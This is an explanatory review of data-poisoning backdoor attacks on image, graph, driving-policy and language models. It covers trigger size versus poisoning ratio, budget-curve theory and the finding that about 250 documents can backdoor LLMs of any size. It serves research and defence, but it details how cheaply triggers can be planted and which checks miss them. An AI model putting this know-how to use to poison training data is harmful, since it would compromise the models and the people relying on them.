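# The cost and detectability of data-poisoning backdoor attacks

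## What is a backdoor attack, and what does the attacker pay for?

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model behaves as its owner expects on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an output that the attacker chose in advance. An attacker with access to the finished model could plant the rule by editing its parameters. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data, by adding or altering examples, and the model learns the rule when the victim trains it on that data.

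Research on these attacks starts in 2017. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model and gets back one that passes the accuracy check but contains a backdoor. They built such models for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and for US traffic signs, where a sticker about the size of a Post-it note made the model classify more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who could not access the model or see the training data and could only add a few pictures to the training set of a face-recognition system. Someone wearing a particular pair of glasses could then pass for a person the attacker had chosen.

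### How altered pictures become a rule

A classifier might sort small colour photographs into ten classes, including birds, frogs and horses. The standard dataset for this task, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. An attacker might choose "bird" as the target label and a black-and-white patch of 3 by 3 pixels in one corner as the trigger. The attacker then puts the patch on 500 photographs of things other than birds and labels each one "bird". Because these poisoned samples have false labels, this is a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned samples would all be correctly labelled photographs of birds.

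Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. A picture of a frog looks like a frog, so when it is labelled "bird" its loss starts out large. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) points out that the usual training method gives more weight to examples on which the model does badly. The 500 poisoned pictures therefore have a strong effect on the parameters. They also push the parameters in the same direction, since the patch is the one thing they all share and the clean pictures lack. Learning to associate the patch with "bird" reduces the loss on all 500 at once, though the model could in principle memorise each picture separately instead.

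Gu and colleagues made the contrast even starker by keeping the original digits in the training set and adding stamped copies. The same digit then appeared twice, once clean with its true label and once stamped with a false one, and only the trigger distinguished the two images. In the first layer of the trained network, they found filters that responded specifically to the trigger.

The model also tends to learn the rule early in training. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran many attacks against many defences in their benchmark, *BackdoorBench*. They found that the loss on poisoned samples usually falls faster than the loss on clean ones, and that a model rarely forgets a poisoned sample once it has fitted it. The small corner patch was an exception, they suspect because the random cropping common in image training sometimes cuts the patch off.

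After training, the model correctly classifies a photograph of a frog that was not in the training set. When the attacker adds the patch to that photograph, the model classifies it as a bird.

### Measuring the attack

Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the target label. Turner and colleagues write it as

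$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right],$$

where *f* is the trained model, *T* applies the trigger to the input *x*, and *y* is the true label. The condition on the right leaves out pictures that really are birds. Without it, an honest model on ten equal classes would already score about 10%. Definitions vary a little between papers: Chen and colleagues counted a prediction only if the model's confidence exceeded 0.85, which makes their success rates somewhat conservative.

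A competent backdoor attack barely changes accuracy on clean data. On MNIST, Gu and colleagues found that backdoored networks had an error rate on clean digits at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, and sometimes lower. A victim who tests only on clean held-out data will see nothing wrong.

The size of the attack takes more numbers to describe. The poison count in the example is 500, and the poisoning ratio, taken over the whole training set, is 500 out of 50,000, or 1%. Trigger size is how much of an input the trigger occupies: the patch covers 9 of 1,024 pixels, about 0.9%. Trigger strength, written α, is how far the trigger moves the input from its original value. For a pattern *k* blended into an image *x*, Chen and colleagues use

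$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x.$$

At α = 1 the pattern replaces the image. At α = 0.02 each pixel keeps 98% of its old value.

A trigger's size and strength can vary independently. A solid corner patch is tiny but at full strength, whereas a cartoon blended over the whole photograph at α = 0.02 covers every pixel but is very faint. The strength can also differ between training and use. Chen and colleagues blended glasses into their poisoned pictures at α = 0.2, faint enough that people would have trouble noticing them, and then tested the backdoor with the glasses at full strength.

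Values of α are not always comparable across papers. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, use the same letter for the length of a shift added to the input, which can be larger than 1.

### A ratio needs its denominator

The same 500 pictures can give very different percentages. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class, so:

| What the 500 poisoned images are divided by | Total | Ratio |
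|---|---|---|
| Whole training set, images altered in place | 50,000 | 1% |
| Whole training set, altered copies added to it | 50,500 | 0.99% |
| One class, if all 500 originals came from it | 5,000 | 10% |
| All images labelled "bird" after the attack | 5,500 | 9.1% |

The difference in poisoning rate between altering existing examples and adding new ones is negligible here, but it grows with the number of poisoned examples. If an attacker adds 5,000 stamped copies to 50,000 originals, the copies equal 10% of the original dataset but make up 9.1% of the enlarged one.

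Published poison fractions use different denominators. Seddik and Seddik define theirs over one of two equal classes, so 2% in their formulas is 1% of all the data. The poison counts in Chen and colleagues (57, 115, 577 and 1,154) are roughly 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of the 115,470 images that their training procedure drew in each pass, or epoch. The smallest count, 57, is about 0.01% of the full dataset of around 600,000 images.

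The 57 poisoned pictures are about one in ten thousand of the whole dataset, but a much larger share of the target person's own pictures. The dataset had 1,283 people, with an average of fewer than 470 images each, so the poisoned pictures would make up about 11% of an average person's file. For someone near the minimum of 100 images, they would make up over a third. A defender who inspects the data person by person would see these larger shares.

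Clean-label attacks poison only pictures that belong to the target class, so the size of that class limits how many pictures they can poison. On CIFAR-10, a clean-label attack that poisons 10% of the whole training set has to poison every picture in the target class.

The poisoning ratio may not always be the right quantity to measure. In a large experiment on language models, which Seddik and Seddik take as their starting point, a nearly constant number of malicious documents was enough to plant a backdoor as the training data grew.

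### Graphs

Some data comes as a graph, which consists of nodes and edges that link pairs of nodes. The nodes might be accounts in a social network, linked by friendships, or Bitcoin transactions, linked by the payments between them. A graph neural network (GNN) computes a list of numbers for each node by repeatedly combining the node's features with those of its neighbours, so a change in a node's surroundings can change what the model predicts for that node.

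In graph classification, a graph neural network gives one label to a whole graph. In *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020) used small graphs of 1,481 Twitter users. Each graph contained a user, the accounts linked to that user and the links among them, and the model had to label the user as fake or genuine. The trigger is a subgraph, a small group of nodes with a fixed pattern of edges. To poison a training graph, the attacker picks some of its nodes at random, replaces the edges among them with the pattern, and changes the graph's label.

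Trigger size here means the number of nodes *t* in the pattern. Zhang and colleagues also track its density, the share of possible edges that are present:

$$\rho = \frac{2e}{t(t-1)},$$

with *e* the number of edges. Five nodes form ten pairs, so a five-node trigger with four edges has a density of 0.4. A group in which every node connects to every other would be an obvious choice of trigger, but a defender could simply search for such groups, especially large ones, where clean graphs rarely contain them. The authors preferred random patterns for that reason. The poisoning ratio works as it does for images: poisoned graphs divided by training graphs.

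Node classification usually involves one large graph, and the model labels its individual nodes. The attack in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) attaches a trigger subgraph to a chosen set of nodes and gives those nodes the target label. Later the attacker attaches a trigger to any node the model should misclassify. The poison count is the number of nodes in the chosen set. The poison rate again depends on the denominator, because often only some of the nodes have labels. In a hypothetical network of 10,000 nodes, 1,000 of them labelled, 50 poisoned nodes are 5% of the labelled nodes and 0.5% of all nodes.

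### Three kinds of cost

An attacker has to get samples into the training set, make the backdoor work, and stay unnoticed. The founding papers assume very different levels of access. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who runs the training and can freely add another thousand poisoned digits, and they report success with backdoored images at "only 10%" of the training set. Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who might be an insider on a data-collection team, for whom every extra picture risks detection. Their attacks worked with 5 poisoned samples for one kind of trigger and 57 for another, among about 600,000. The gap probably has more to do with how freely each attacker could add samples than with any difference in how hard digits and faces are to backdoor.

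A backdoor's usefulness depends on how many inputs can activate it, as well as on its ASR. Chen and colleagues achieved 100% ASR with 5 poisoned samples, but only slightly noisy versions of a single photograph activated that backdoor. They needed about ten times as many samples for a backdoor that anyone could activate by wearing the right glasses. The attacker must also be able to present the trigger during the attack. A pattern blended over an entire image is awkward to produce in front of a camera, which is why Chen and colleagues used glasses.

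The attacker may be caught when someone inspects the training data, tests the finished model, or spots the trigger in use. Some of these checks are weak. Chen and colleagues removed the 5% of training images farthest from the average image, and for the two attack strategies they tested, this removed none of the poisoned ones.

Saving on one of these costs often adds to another. Suppose the attacker wants a less conspicuous trigger. When Chen and colleagues blended large purple sunglasses into 57 training pictures, the ASR was above 90%. With large black-framed glasses, which cover less of the face, the same 57 pictures gave 7.25%, and matching the sunglasses took about ten times as many. Their cartoon pattern behaved similarly at the moment of use. With 115 poisoned pictures blended at α = 0.02, a test-time strength of 0.2 gave an ASR of 83%, while halving that strength cut it to 37%. Getting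 the fainter version above 90% took 577 pictures. (The budget curve, the smallest trigger strength that reaches a given ASR at each poisoning ratio, puts this exchange into a formula.)

Even an attacker with unrestricted access to the training data has reasons to limit the share they poison. Gu and colleagues found that error on clean images rose with the share of backdoored images. Wu and colleagues found that high poisoning ratios can make an attack easier for some defences to remove, because poisoned and clean samples become easier to tell apart.

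The attacker's steepest trade-off is in the labels, because false labels make the backdoor easy to teach but also easy to find. Turner and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to score a training set with 100 poisoned images among 50,000. The roughly 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, compared with an average of 0.6 in a random draw of 300. Twenty frogs and trucks labelled "bird", all with the same patch in the corner, are enough to reveal the attack, even though the other 80 poisoned images are still in the data. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) also treats mismatched labels as the conspicuous weakness of dirty-label attacks, and rates clean-label attacks as far harder to detect.

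The standard attack works poorly if the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels, because the model can recognise a stamped bird from its wings and beak without relying much on the patch. When Turner and colleagues restricted the attack to correctly labelled pictures, it mostly failed, with only one class getting past 50% ASR even at 25% poisoning. The 25% must be a share of the target class, since that class is only a tenth of the data. It comes to 1,250 pictures, or 2.5% of the whole set.

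Researchers got clean labels to work by slightly distorting the poisoned pictures, which made the object shown, such as a bird, harder for a model to recognise and the trigger patch useful again. This takes extra preparation, including training a separate model to compute the distortions, and too much distortion makes the picture look wrong to people. According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label attacks in general need a higher poisoning rate than attacks with false labels and still succeed less often.

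## How does trigger size trade against the poisoning ratio?

Chen and colleagues had to poison more pictures when they made their triggers less conspicuous, but their experiments give only a few points on that trade-off. In September 2026, Seddik and Seddik derived the whole curve for a classifier simple enough to solve exactly. An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many samples needs a trigger ten times stronger if the classifier is linear, but only about three times stronger if it can learn a feature that detects the trigger.

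### The model

Each input is a list of numbers with the label +1 or −1. The two classes of clean inputs are equally large and normally distributed around the centres μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much inputs within a class vary in each direction. The attacker takes a fraction π of the +1 class (the source class), adds αv to each of those inputs, and changes their label to −1 (the target class). The unit vector v is the trigger's direction, and α is its strength. During the attack, the attacker adds the same αv to new source inputs, and the ASR is the share of them that the model labels −1.

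Two numbers describe the geometry:

$$S = \sqrt{\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu}, \qquad T = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}.$$

S is half the distance between the two class centres, measured in within-class standard deviations. T is the trigger's length in the same unit, so a trigger of strength α moves an input by αT standard deviations. The best classifier without a backdoor has accuracy Φ(S), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The example from here on uses S = 1.5 and T = 1, so the class centres are 3 standard deviations apart and clean accuracy is 93.3%.

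The formulas below also assume that the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes. A model trained on clean data then misclassifies triggered source inputs at its ordinary error rate, 6.7% in the example. If the trigger pointed towards the target class instead, it would make that model misclassify them without any poisoning, and Seddik and Seddik do not count that as a backdoor.

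The classifier computes a score and outputs its sign:

$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}\,(u^\top x)^2 + c.$$

Training fits w, β and c to minimise the average squared difference between the score and the label. With β = 0, the model is an ordinary linear classifier. It represents "lazy" training, in which a network's internal features stay close to their random starting values and only the weights on them change. In the feature-learning version, u points along the trigger direction, adjusted for the covariance, and training also sets β.

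### Where the exponents come from

In the linear case, the poisoned samples pull the weights w towards −v. The strength of the pull depends on how many poisoned samples there are and on how far they lie along v, so it is roughly proportional to πα. A triggered test input lies a further distance α along v. Its score therefore drops by about α × πα, or πα². To keep the attack equally effective with fewer poisoned samples, the attacker has to hold πα² constant, which means

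$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/2}.$$

The squared term changes the arithmetic. On a poisoned sample with a strong trigger, (uᵀx)² is about α². Training gives this term a weight β that is again proportional to the share of poisoned samples and to the size of the feature on them, so β is of order πα². It is negative, which pushes inputs with a large squared term towards the target class. On a triggered test input the term is about α² once more, and the score drops by about πα² × α², or πα⁴. Holding πα⁴ constant gives

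$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}.$$

On clean data β is exactly zero, so the detector exists only because of the poison.

As π becomes small and α large, the two success rates approach

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{lin}} = \Phi\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{e}{e+2}\right), \qquad e = \pi\alpha^2T^2,$$

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{feat}} = \Phi\left(-S + \frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{q}{q+4}\right), \qquad q = \pi\alpha^4T^4.$$

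Neither e/(e+2) nor q/(q+4) can reach 1, so there is a ceiling on the ASR:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1+S^2}{S}\right).$$

This ceiling is 98.5% in the example and never below 97.7%, because S + 1/S is always at least 2. It exists because squared-error training fits the poisoned samples to a score of exactly −1 and penalises overshooting, so even a very strong trigger only brings the average score of triggered inputs down to −1. Individual inputs still vary along the direction that separates the classes, and a few look so much like the source class that their score stays positive. Feature learning doesn't change the ceiling, but it lets the attacker reach it with a much weaker trigger. A loss function that did not penalise overshooting might well give a different ceiling.

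Clean accuracy barely changes in either case. To first order in π, poisoning lowers accuracy on the source class and raises it on the target class by the same amount, so the average changes only by a term of order π². Seddik and Seddik conclude that the attack leaves no first-order signature for a defender to detect. That holds for overall accuracy, but measuring each class separately gives a defender slightly more evidence. In the example with π = 0.01, their expansion gives a shift of 0.28 percentage points in each class, whatever the trigger strength. This shift would be hard to use in practice because it is about the standard error of an accuracy measured on 8,000 test examples, and the defender would need to know the accuracy of an unpoisoned model.

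### What the curve costs in numbers

The budget curve comes from solving for α at a target success rate *a*:

$$\alpha_{\text{lin}} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{2k}{(1-k)\,\pi}\right)^{1/2}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{feat}} = \frac{1}{T}\left(\frac{4k}{(1-k)\,\pi}\right)^{1/4}, \qquad k = \frac{S\,(S+\Phi^{-1}(a))}{1+2S^2}.$$

For an ASR of 0.9 in the example, k is 0.759. The formulas hold in the limit of very small π. At π = 0.01 they are already accurate for the linear model but somewhat optimistic for the feature learner, so the last column gives the strength from the exact solution.

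| π (share of source class) | Share of all training data | α, linear | α, feature learner (limit) | α, feature learner (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 25 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.05% | 79 | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005% | 251 | 18.8 | 19.4 |

The class centres are only 3 units apart, so a trigger of strength 251 moves an input more than 80 times the distance between the classes. An auditor who assumed a linear model would reasonably conclude that nobody could hide such a trigger, but would overestimate the strength needed against a model that learns features by a factor of about 13. That factor grows as π shrinks. The smaller trigger still moves an input 19 standard deviations along one direction, which is not faint unless T is large and the attacker can find a direction in which the data hardly vary.

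Fixing u on the trigger direction is an idealisation, since a real network has to learn that direction. Seddik and Seddik also tested a model that learned u during training, at π = 0.1. The learned direction had 95% of the maximum possible overlap with the trigger at α = 4 and 64% at α = 16, and the resulting ASR was within 0.03 of the best achievable.

Partial overlap between a feature and the trigger is often enough. Once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of its maximum, the attack follows the law that allows a smaller trigger. This threshold is 32% at π = 0.01 but only 10% at π = 0.0001. At π = 0.0001, the paper's approximate formula for partly learned features gives a trigger size of about 38 for a feature with half the maximum overlap, compared with 19 for perfect overlap and 251 for none. A random direction that training never moves typically barely overlaps with the trigger. For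 a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 colour values, the typical overlap is under 2%.

### How well do image data fit the curve?

Seddik and Seddik tested the formulas on handwritten 3s against 8s from MNIST, pullovers against coats from Fashion-MNIST (a similar dataset of clothing pictures), and ships against birds from CIFAR-10. For their main test, they trained on artificial points rather than the pictures. They estimated the class means and covariance of each pair, drew 10,000 points from normal distributions with those values, and poisoned a fraction of the source class. They then searched for the trigger strength that gave an ASR of 0.6 or 0.9 at values of π between 0.01 and 0.36. The fitted exponents were close to −1/4 with the squared term and −1/2 without it.

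So the formulas hold for a finite sample and a realistic covariance, but this test does not show whether the same is true for photographs, which are not normally distributed. The π in the bottom row of the table is also a hundred times smaller than the smallest they tested. In an experiment more relevant to real systems, they trained the same neural network in a lazy and in a feature-learning regime, and the feature learner needed a weaker trigger at every poisoning ratio. This supports the ordering of the two curves, but the fitted exponents come from the one-neuron model.

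Some of the published success rates probably exaggerate the gap between models with and without feature learning. On MNIST with π = 0.01 and α = 1, the ASR was 0.97 with feature learning and 0.15 for the linear model without it. But the feature-learning model also had a higher clean accuracy, 0.97 against 0.85, although the theory predicts that the two should be equal. On CIFAR-10 with the same settings, the ASR was 0.53 with feature learning and 0.33 without. The linear model's clean accuracy was 0.66, so its ordinary mistakes would produce an ASR of about 0.33 even without a backdoor. At α = 3, the CIFAR-10 ASRs were 0.97 and 0.28, a gap much too large for ordinary mistakes to explain.

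Chen and colleagues' cartoon trigger allows a rough check of the linear and feature-learning laws on a real face-recognition network. When they halved the trigger's strength at test time, five times as many poisoned images were enough to bring the ASR back up. Halving only the test strength should require twice as many poisoned images under the linear law and four times as many under the feature-learning law. The result is consistent with both laws, because Chen and colleagues tried no number between the original and five times that.

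### Does this explain constant poison counts?

Seddik and Seddik's law does not amount to a mechanism for the nearly constant poison count in the language-model experiment, though they offer it as one and call it the theoretical counterpart of that result.

If the corpus grows 20 times larger while the number of poisoned samples stays fixed, the ratio π falls to a twentieth of its old value. Under the feature-learning law, the trigger must then be stronger by a factor of 20^(1/4), or about 2.1, compared with 4.5 for a linear model. The same number of samples would suffice with an unchanged trigger only if the exponent were zero. With feature learning, the attacker needs a much smaller increase in trigger strength than a linear analysis suggests, but the required strength still grows with the corpus.

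The model could not have produced a constant count of poisoned samples, because it assumes unlimited training data and its equations include only the shares of the three clouds. Explaining a constant count would require accounting for training on a finite sample, which Seddik and Seddik leave to future work. It would also require defining trigger strength for a phrase, which is either present in a document or absent.

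### When the attacker cannot choose the test trigger

So far the attacker has used the same trigger strength in training and in the attack, but the two often differ. For example, an attacker can make the trigger in training pictures as strong as they like, while a sticker on a stop sign can only be so large. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, held the test trigger fixed and varied the training trigger. As the training trigger became stronger, the ASR rose to a peak and then fell.

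Their setting resembles the linear model above, with two normally distributed classes and an attacker who shifts some samples by αv and flips their labels. They define the poisoning ratio φ as a fraction of the whole training set. Their classifiers are also linear but include a penalty λ on large weights, and the analysis covers problems with about as many input dimensions as training samples.

The ASR depends on how much weight the trained model puts on the trigger direction v. If the training trigger is very weak, the poisoned samples look like ordinary mislabelled examples, and the model learns little from the trigger. If it is moderate, the model can fit the poisoned samples only by putting substantial weight on v. If it is very strong, a small weight is enough, because the weight multiplies a large displacement and moves the samples well past the decision boundary. The loss on them is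 then close to zero, so training does little to increase the weight further. A modest trigger at test time then has little effect, because both the weight and the displacement are small.

For squared loss, when the trigger is unrelated to the class difference, Flynn and colleagues find that the weight along v is

$$h_v(\alpha) = \frac{A\,\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2},$$

where A, B and C do not depend on α. The weight grows in proportion to α at first and eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/α. It is largest at

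$$\alpha_\star^2 = \frac{B}{C} = \frac{1+\tau g_{\mu\mu}}{\tau\,\varphi\, g_{vv}\,\bigl(1+\tau(1-\varphi)\,g_{\mu\mu}\bigr)}.$$

The factor τ corrects for the limited sample size. The terms g_μμ and g_vv measure the class difference and the trigger, after discounting each direction for the penalty and the variance of the data along it. When the poisoning ratio is small, the formula simplifies to about 1/(τφg_vv), so the best training strength scales as φ^(−1/2).

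That is the linear exponent again, and it is no coincidence. In the linear solution of Seddik and Seddik, with T = 1 and small π, the weight on the trigger direction is proportional to

$$\frac{\pi\alpha}{1+\pi\alpha^2/2},$$

which has the same shape and peaks at α = √(2/π), or about 14 when π = 0.01. They see no peak in the ASR because their test trigger grows along with the training trigger. The falling weight multiplies a rising displacement, and the product climbs steadily to the ceiling.

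The attacker can't avoid the linear law by changing the training strength either. At the best training strength, the weight on v is proportional to √φ. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many samples and chooses the best strength for each ratio, the weight is still ten times smaller, so the test trigger has to be ten times stronger.

Flynn and colleagues prove that the weight also peaks for the logistic loss, which is closer to what classifiers normally use, and then falls roughly as (log α)/α. They also found that clean accuracy rises with the training strength, because weakly triggered samples confuse the model about the real classes, while strongly triggered ones are distinct enough not to interfere with the rest of the task. The improvement depends on having limited data. In their CIFAR-10 calculation, noise from the finite sample made up about 20% of the variance of the model's score.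 With unlimited data the effect vanishes for strong triggers, which fits the flat clean accuracy in the model of Seddik and Seddik. An overly strong training trigger is therefore less effective but also does less damage to clean accuracy, so checking clean accuracy is least informative for attacks that use one.

To see whether these results hold for deep networks, they trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers, to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. They poisoned with φ = 0.05 and a patch of 2 by 2 pixels in the top left corner, and tried 20 training strengths from 0 to 1.5 while keeping the test strength at 0.5. Because the patch covers only 12 colour values, a test strength of 0.5 changes each of them by about 14% of its full range. Averaged over 25 runs, the ASR again peaked at an intermediate training strength and clean accuracy again rose.

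Chen and colleagues used glasses as the trigger, faint in training and at full strength in the attack. The peak may explain some of the trigger's success, but the researchers did not test whether a stronger trigger in training would have worked less well.

### Which direction is cheapest?

The two theories appear to contradict each other about which direction the attacker should choose for the trigger. Seddik and Seddik write that a trigger is easier to plant along a direction in which the data vary a lot. Flynn and colleagues prove for squared loss that the best direction is the one in which the data vary least, because the classifier has little signal there to counteract the change. They found the same pattern in a ResNet-18 when they used 20 directions with different variances as triggers.

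The formula in the first paper agrees with the second paper. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 0.1 along the trigger direction, a trigger of length 1 moves them by ten standard deviations, so T = 10. If the standard deviation is 10, T = 0.1. The required α is proportional to 1/T, so it is a hundred times smaller for the direction with less variation. For their own image tests, Seddik and Seddik chose the direction of greatest variance to simulate a stealthy attacker, but by their formula this direction requires the largest α.

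Part of the confusion comes from the unit used for trigger strength. If one measures a trigger in standard deviations, as αT, the success-rate formulas no longer depend on its direction, so all triggers with the same αT work equally well. The attacker can then use a longer trigger in a high-variance direction without making it look more unusual relative to the data, which could matter against a defence that searches for unusual directions. Flynn and colleagues instead measure the trigger's length and fix it at test time, so their attacker cannot use a longer trigger to compensate for a noisy direction.

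The penalty on large weights limits the advantage of having little variance along the trigger. In Seddik and Seddik's model, which has no such penalty, the cost falls towards zero as that variance does. In Flynn and colleagues' model, the cost levels off once the variance is small compared with the penalty. With the settings from one of their simulations, their formula gives a peak weight of about 0.32 at α = 2.0 when the variance is 0.2, and about 0.18 at α = 3.5 when the variance is 1.8.

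### From strength to patch size

In a photograph, α depends on both the trigger's size and its contrast. If a patch of n by n pixels changes each of the three colour values by an amount c, its length is c·n·√3. Enlarging the patch from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 at the same contrast multiplies α by 5/3. If T stayed the same, the attacker could cut the poisoning ratio by a factor of nearly 8 under the feature-learning law and almost 3 under the linear law.

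However, T would probably shrink as the patch grew. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so clean pictures already vary more along the direction of a larger uniform patch. If all the pixels under the patch always became lighter or darker together, T would shrink exactly as fast as α grew, and the attacker would gain nothing from a larger patch. In real pictures, pixels vary together only partly, so enlarging a patch would probably help less than the simple calculation suggests.

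Published attacks are a poor guide to the effect of patch size because they differ in many other ways. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) reproduced several attacks on CIFAR-10 under the conditions of the original papers. The clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, with 500 poisoned images and a 3-by-3-pixel patch, succeeded 86% of the time. A "hidden trigger" attack, with 800 poisoned images and an 8-by-8-pixel patch, succeeded 69% of the time. The hidden-trigger attack did worse despite using more poisoned images and a patch with about seven times the area, presumably because it never shows the patch in the training images. It instead distorts them so that a network processes them much as it would a patched image.

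Schwarzschild and colleagues found that details of the victim's training could matter more than the attacker's budget. The hidden-trigger attack's success rate fell to as low as 18% when the victim used a ResNet-18 instead of the original work's small network. Ordinary data augmentation, such as flipping and cropping the training pictures, greatly weakened every attack they tried. So did limiting the distortion of the poisoned pictures more tightly, to 8 brightness levels out of 255. They also rejected comparing attacks by poisoning percentage, because success at a fixed percentage still depended on dataset size. A budget curve for one network and training procedure may therefore be a poor guide to another.

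In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) trained networks to drive a simulated racing car by imitating recorded examples, each pairing a 96-by-96-pixel picture with the expert's action. They put a red 3-by-3-pixel patch, about 0.1% of the picture, on some of the frames in which the expert pressed the accelerator. They left the recorded actions unchanged, so this was a clean-label attack. Poisoning 5% of the accelerator frames, or 2.31% of all frames, was enough for the patch to make the car accelerate almost every time. A larger patch could therefore have improved the attack very little at that ratio.

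The trigger's pattern also mattered. Over ten training runs at the same poisoning ratio, the red patch triggered acceleration on 96% of frames, while a patch of random grey noise of the same size did so on 80%. A network trained on clean data accelerated on 31% of them. Kalra and colleagues suggest that simple defences are less likely to catch the noise patch, but that it may need more poisoned frames to work as well as the red one. Driving performance without the trigger was nearly identical for all three networks. It stayed roughly stable until the attacker had poisoned 70–80% of the accelerator frames and collapsed at 100%, when the network had no examples of accelerating without the patch.

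The damage from a working backdoor depended heavily on when the attacker triggered it. With a limit of 100 triggered frames per drive, showing the red patch at random moments lowered the average score from 833 to 795. Kalra and colleagues also tried showing it only when the network was confident that it should do something other than accelerate, such as in a sharp bend, and the average score fell to −4,732. With the same timing and limit, the noise patch lowered the score from 858 to 577.

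## Does the attacker need a share of the data or a fixed number of samples?

Kalra and colleagues measured their attack as a share of the driving frames, and the budget curve also uses a share of the data, but a real attacker has to supply a number of samples. If success depends on the share, the attacker needs more samples as the training set grows, which protects the victim. But if a fixed number is enough, larger training sets help the attacker, who can hide the same few samples among more clean ones.

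For years, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker needed to control a share of the training data. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) wrote that earlier clean-label attacks required, on average, poisoning about 1% of the data. They considered the rates those attacks used unrealistic for the dataset behind CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions from the web, because an attacker would have to change a million images.

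"Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning" describes an attack that mixed 300 poisoned pictures into 3 million captioned pictures. Each poisoned picture had a small checkerboard patch and a caption about the target class. The attack success rate (ASR) was about 50% when the trained model was used as a classifier. The paper then tested smaller datasets with the same number of poisoned pictures. Measuring the ASR at every size would have taken too many training runs, so it measured how much more similar the model's representations of two patched pictures were than those of two ordinary ones. With 300 poisoned pictures, this score stayed about the same from 50,000 pictures to 3 million, although the poisoning ratio fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, the score stayed about the same up to about a million pictures and dropped at two and three million.

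The number needed did grow somewhat with the size of the dataset. Seventy-five poisoned pictures worked as well as 300 in a small dataset but not in a large one, and 300 was probably enough in both, which hid the growth. A second attack in the same paper, which uses no trigger and only tries to make the model misclassify one chosen picture, is also evidence against a fixed number. Three poisoned pictures among 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, while 15 among 15 million succeeded 20%. If only the count mattered, the 15 should have done better. But the two datasets differ in more than size, so this comparison is weak evidence.

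### 250 documents

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant using much smaller sets of chosen examples. Earlier work on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. For a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of training text, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

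Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested a fixed number instead. Seddik and Seddik take this experiment as their starting point. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model from a given amount of compute. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount of text. They trained each of these eight combinations with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the data, and used three random seeds for every run, for a total of 72 models.

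The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. To measure this, they compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly how unpredictable a text is per token, and a rise of more than 50 meant visibly broken text. With 250 documents, every model ended training with a rise of more than 200. With 100, the attack failed. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model the successful attack came to

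$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's data, a share more than 20 times larger. The backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of each run, when the small and large models had seen about the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

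This rules out a requirement proportional to the data, but it can't show that the requirement is exactly constant. Souly and colleagues tried only three counts, so the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 documents, and it could have more than doubled across the range of models without their noticing. A requirement that grew with the fourth root of the dataset's size would be consistent with their results. Much growth is less likely, though, because the runs progressed similarly during training, especially with 500 documents, where they overlapped closely.

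Model size also complicates the comparison. The largest models had the most clean data, which could dilute the poison, but larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which could cancel that effect. The runs on half and double the usual amount of data varied the data fourfold while keeping model size fixed, and the attack worked about equally well in all of them. Beyond that fourfold range, the number of poisoned samples needed in pretraining may stay constant partly because larger models learn from fewer examples.

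### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

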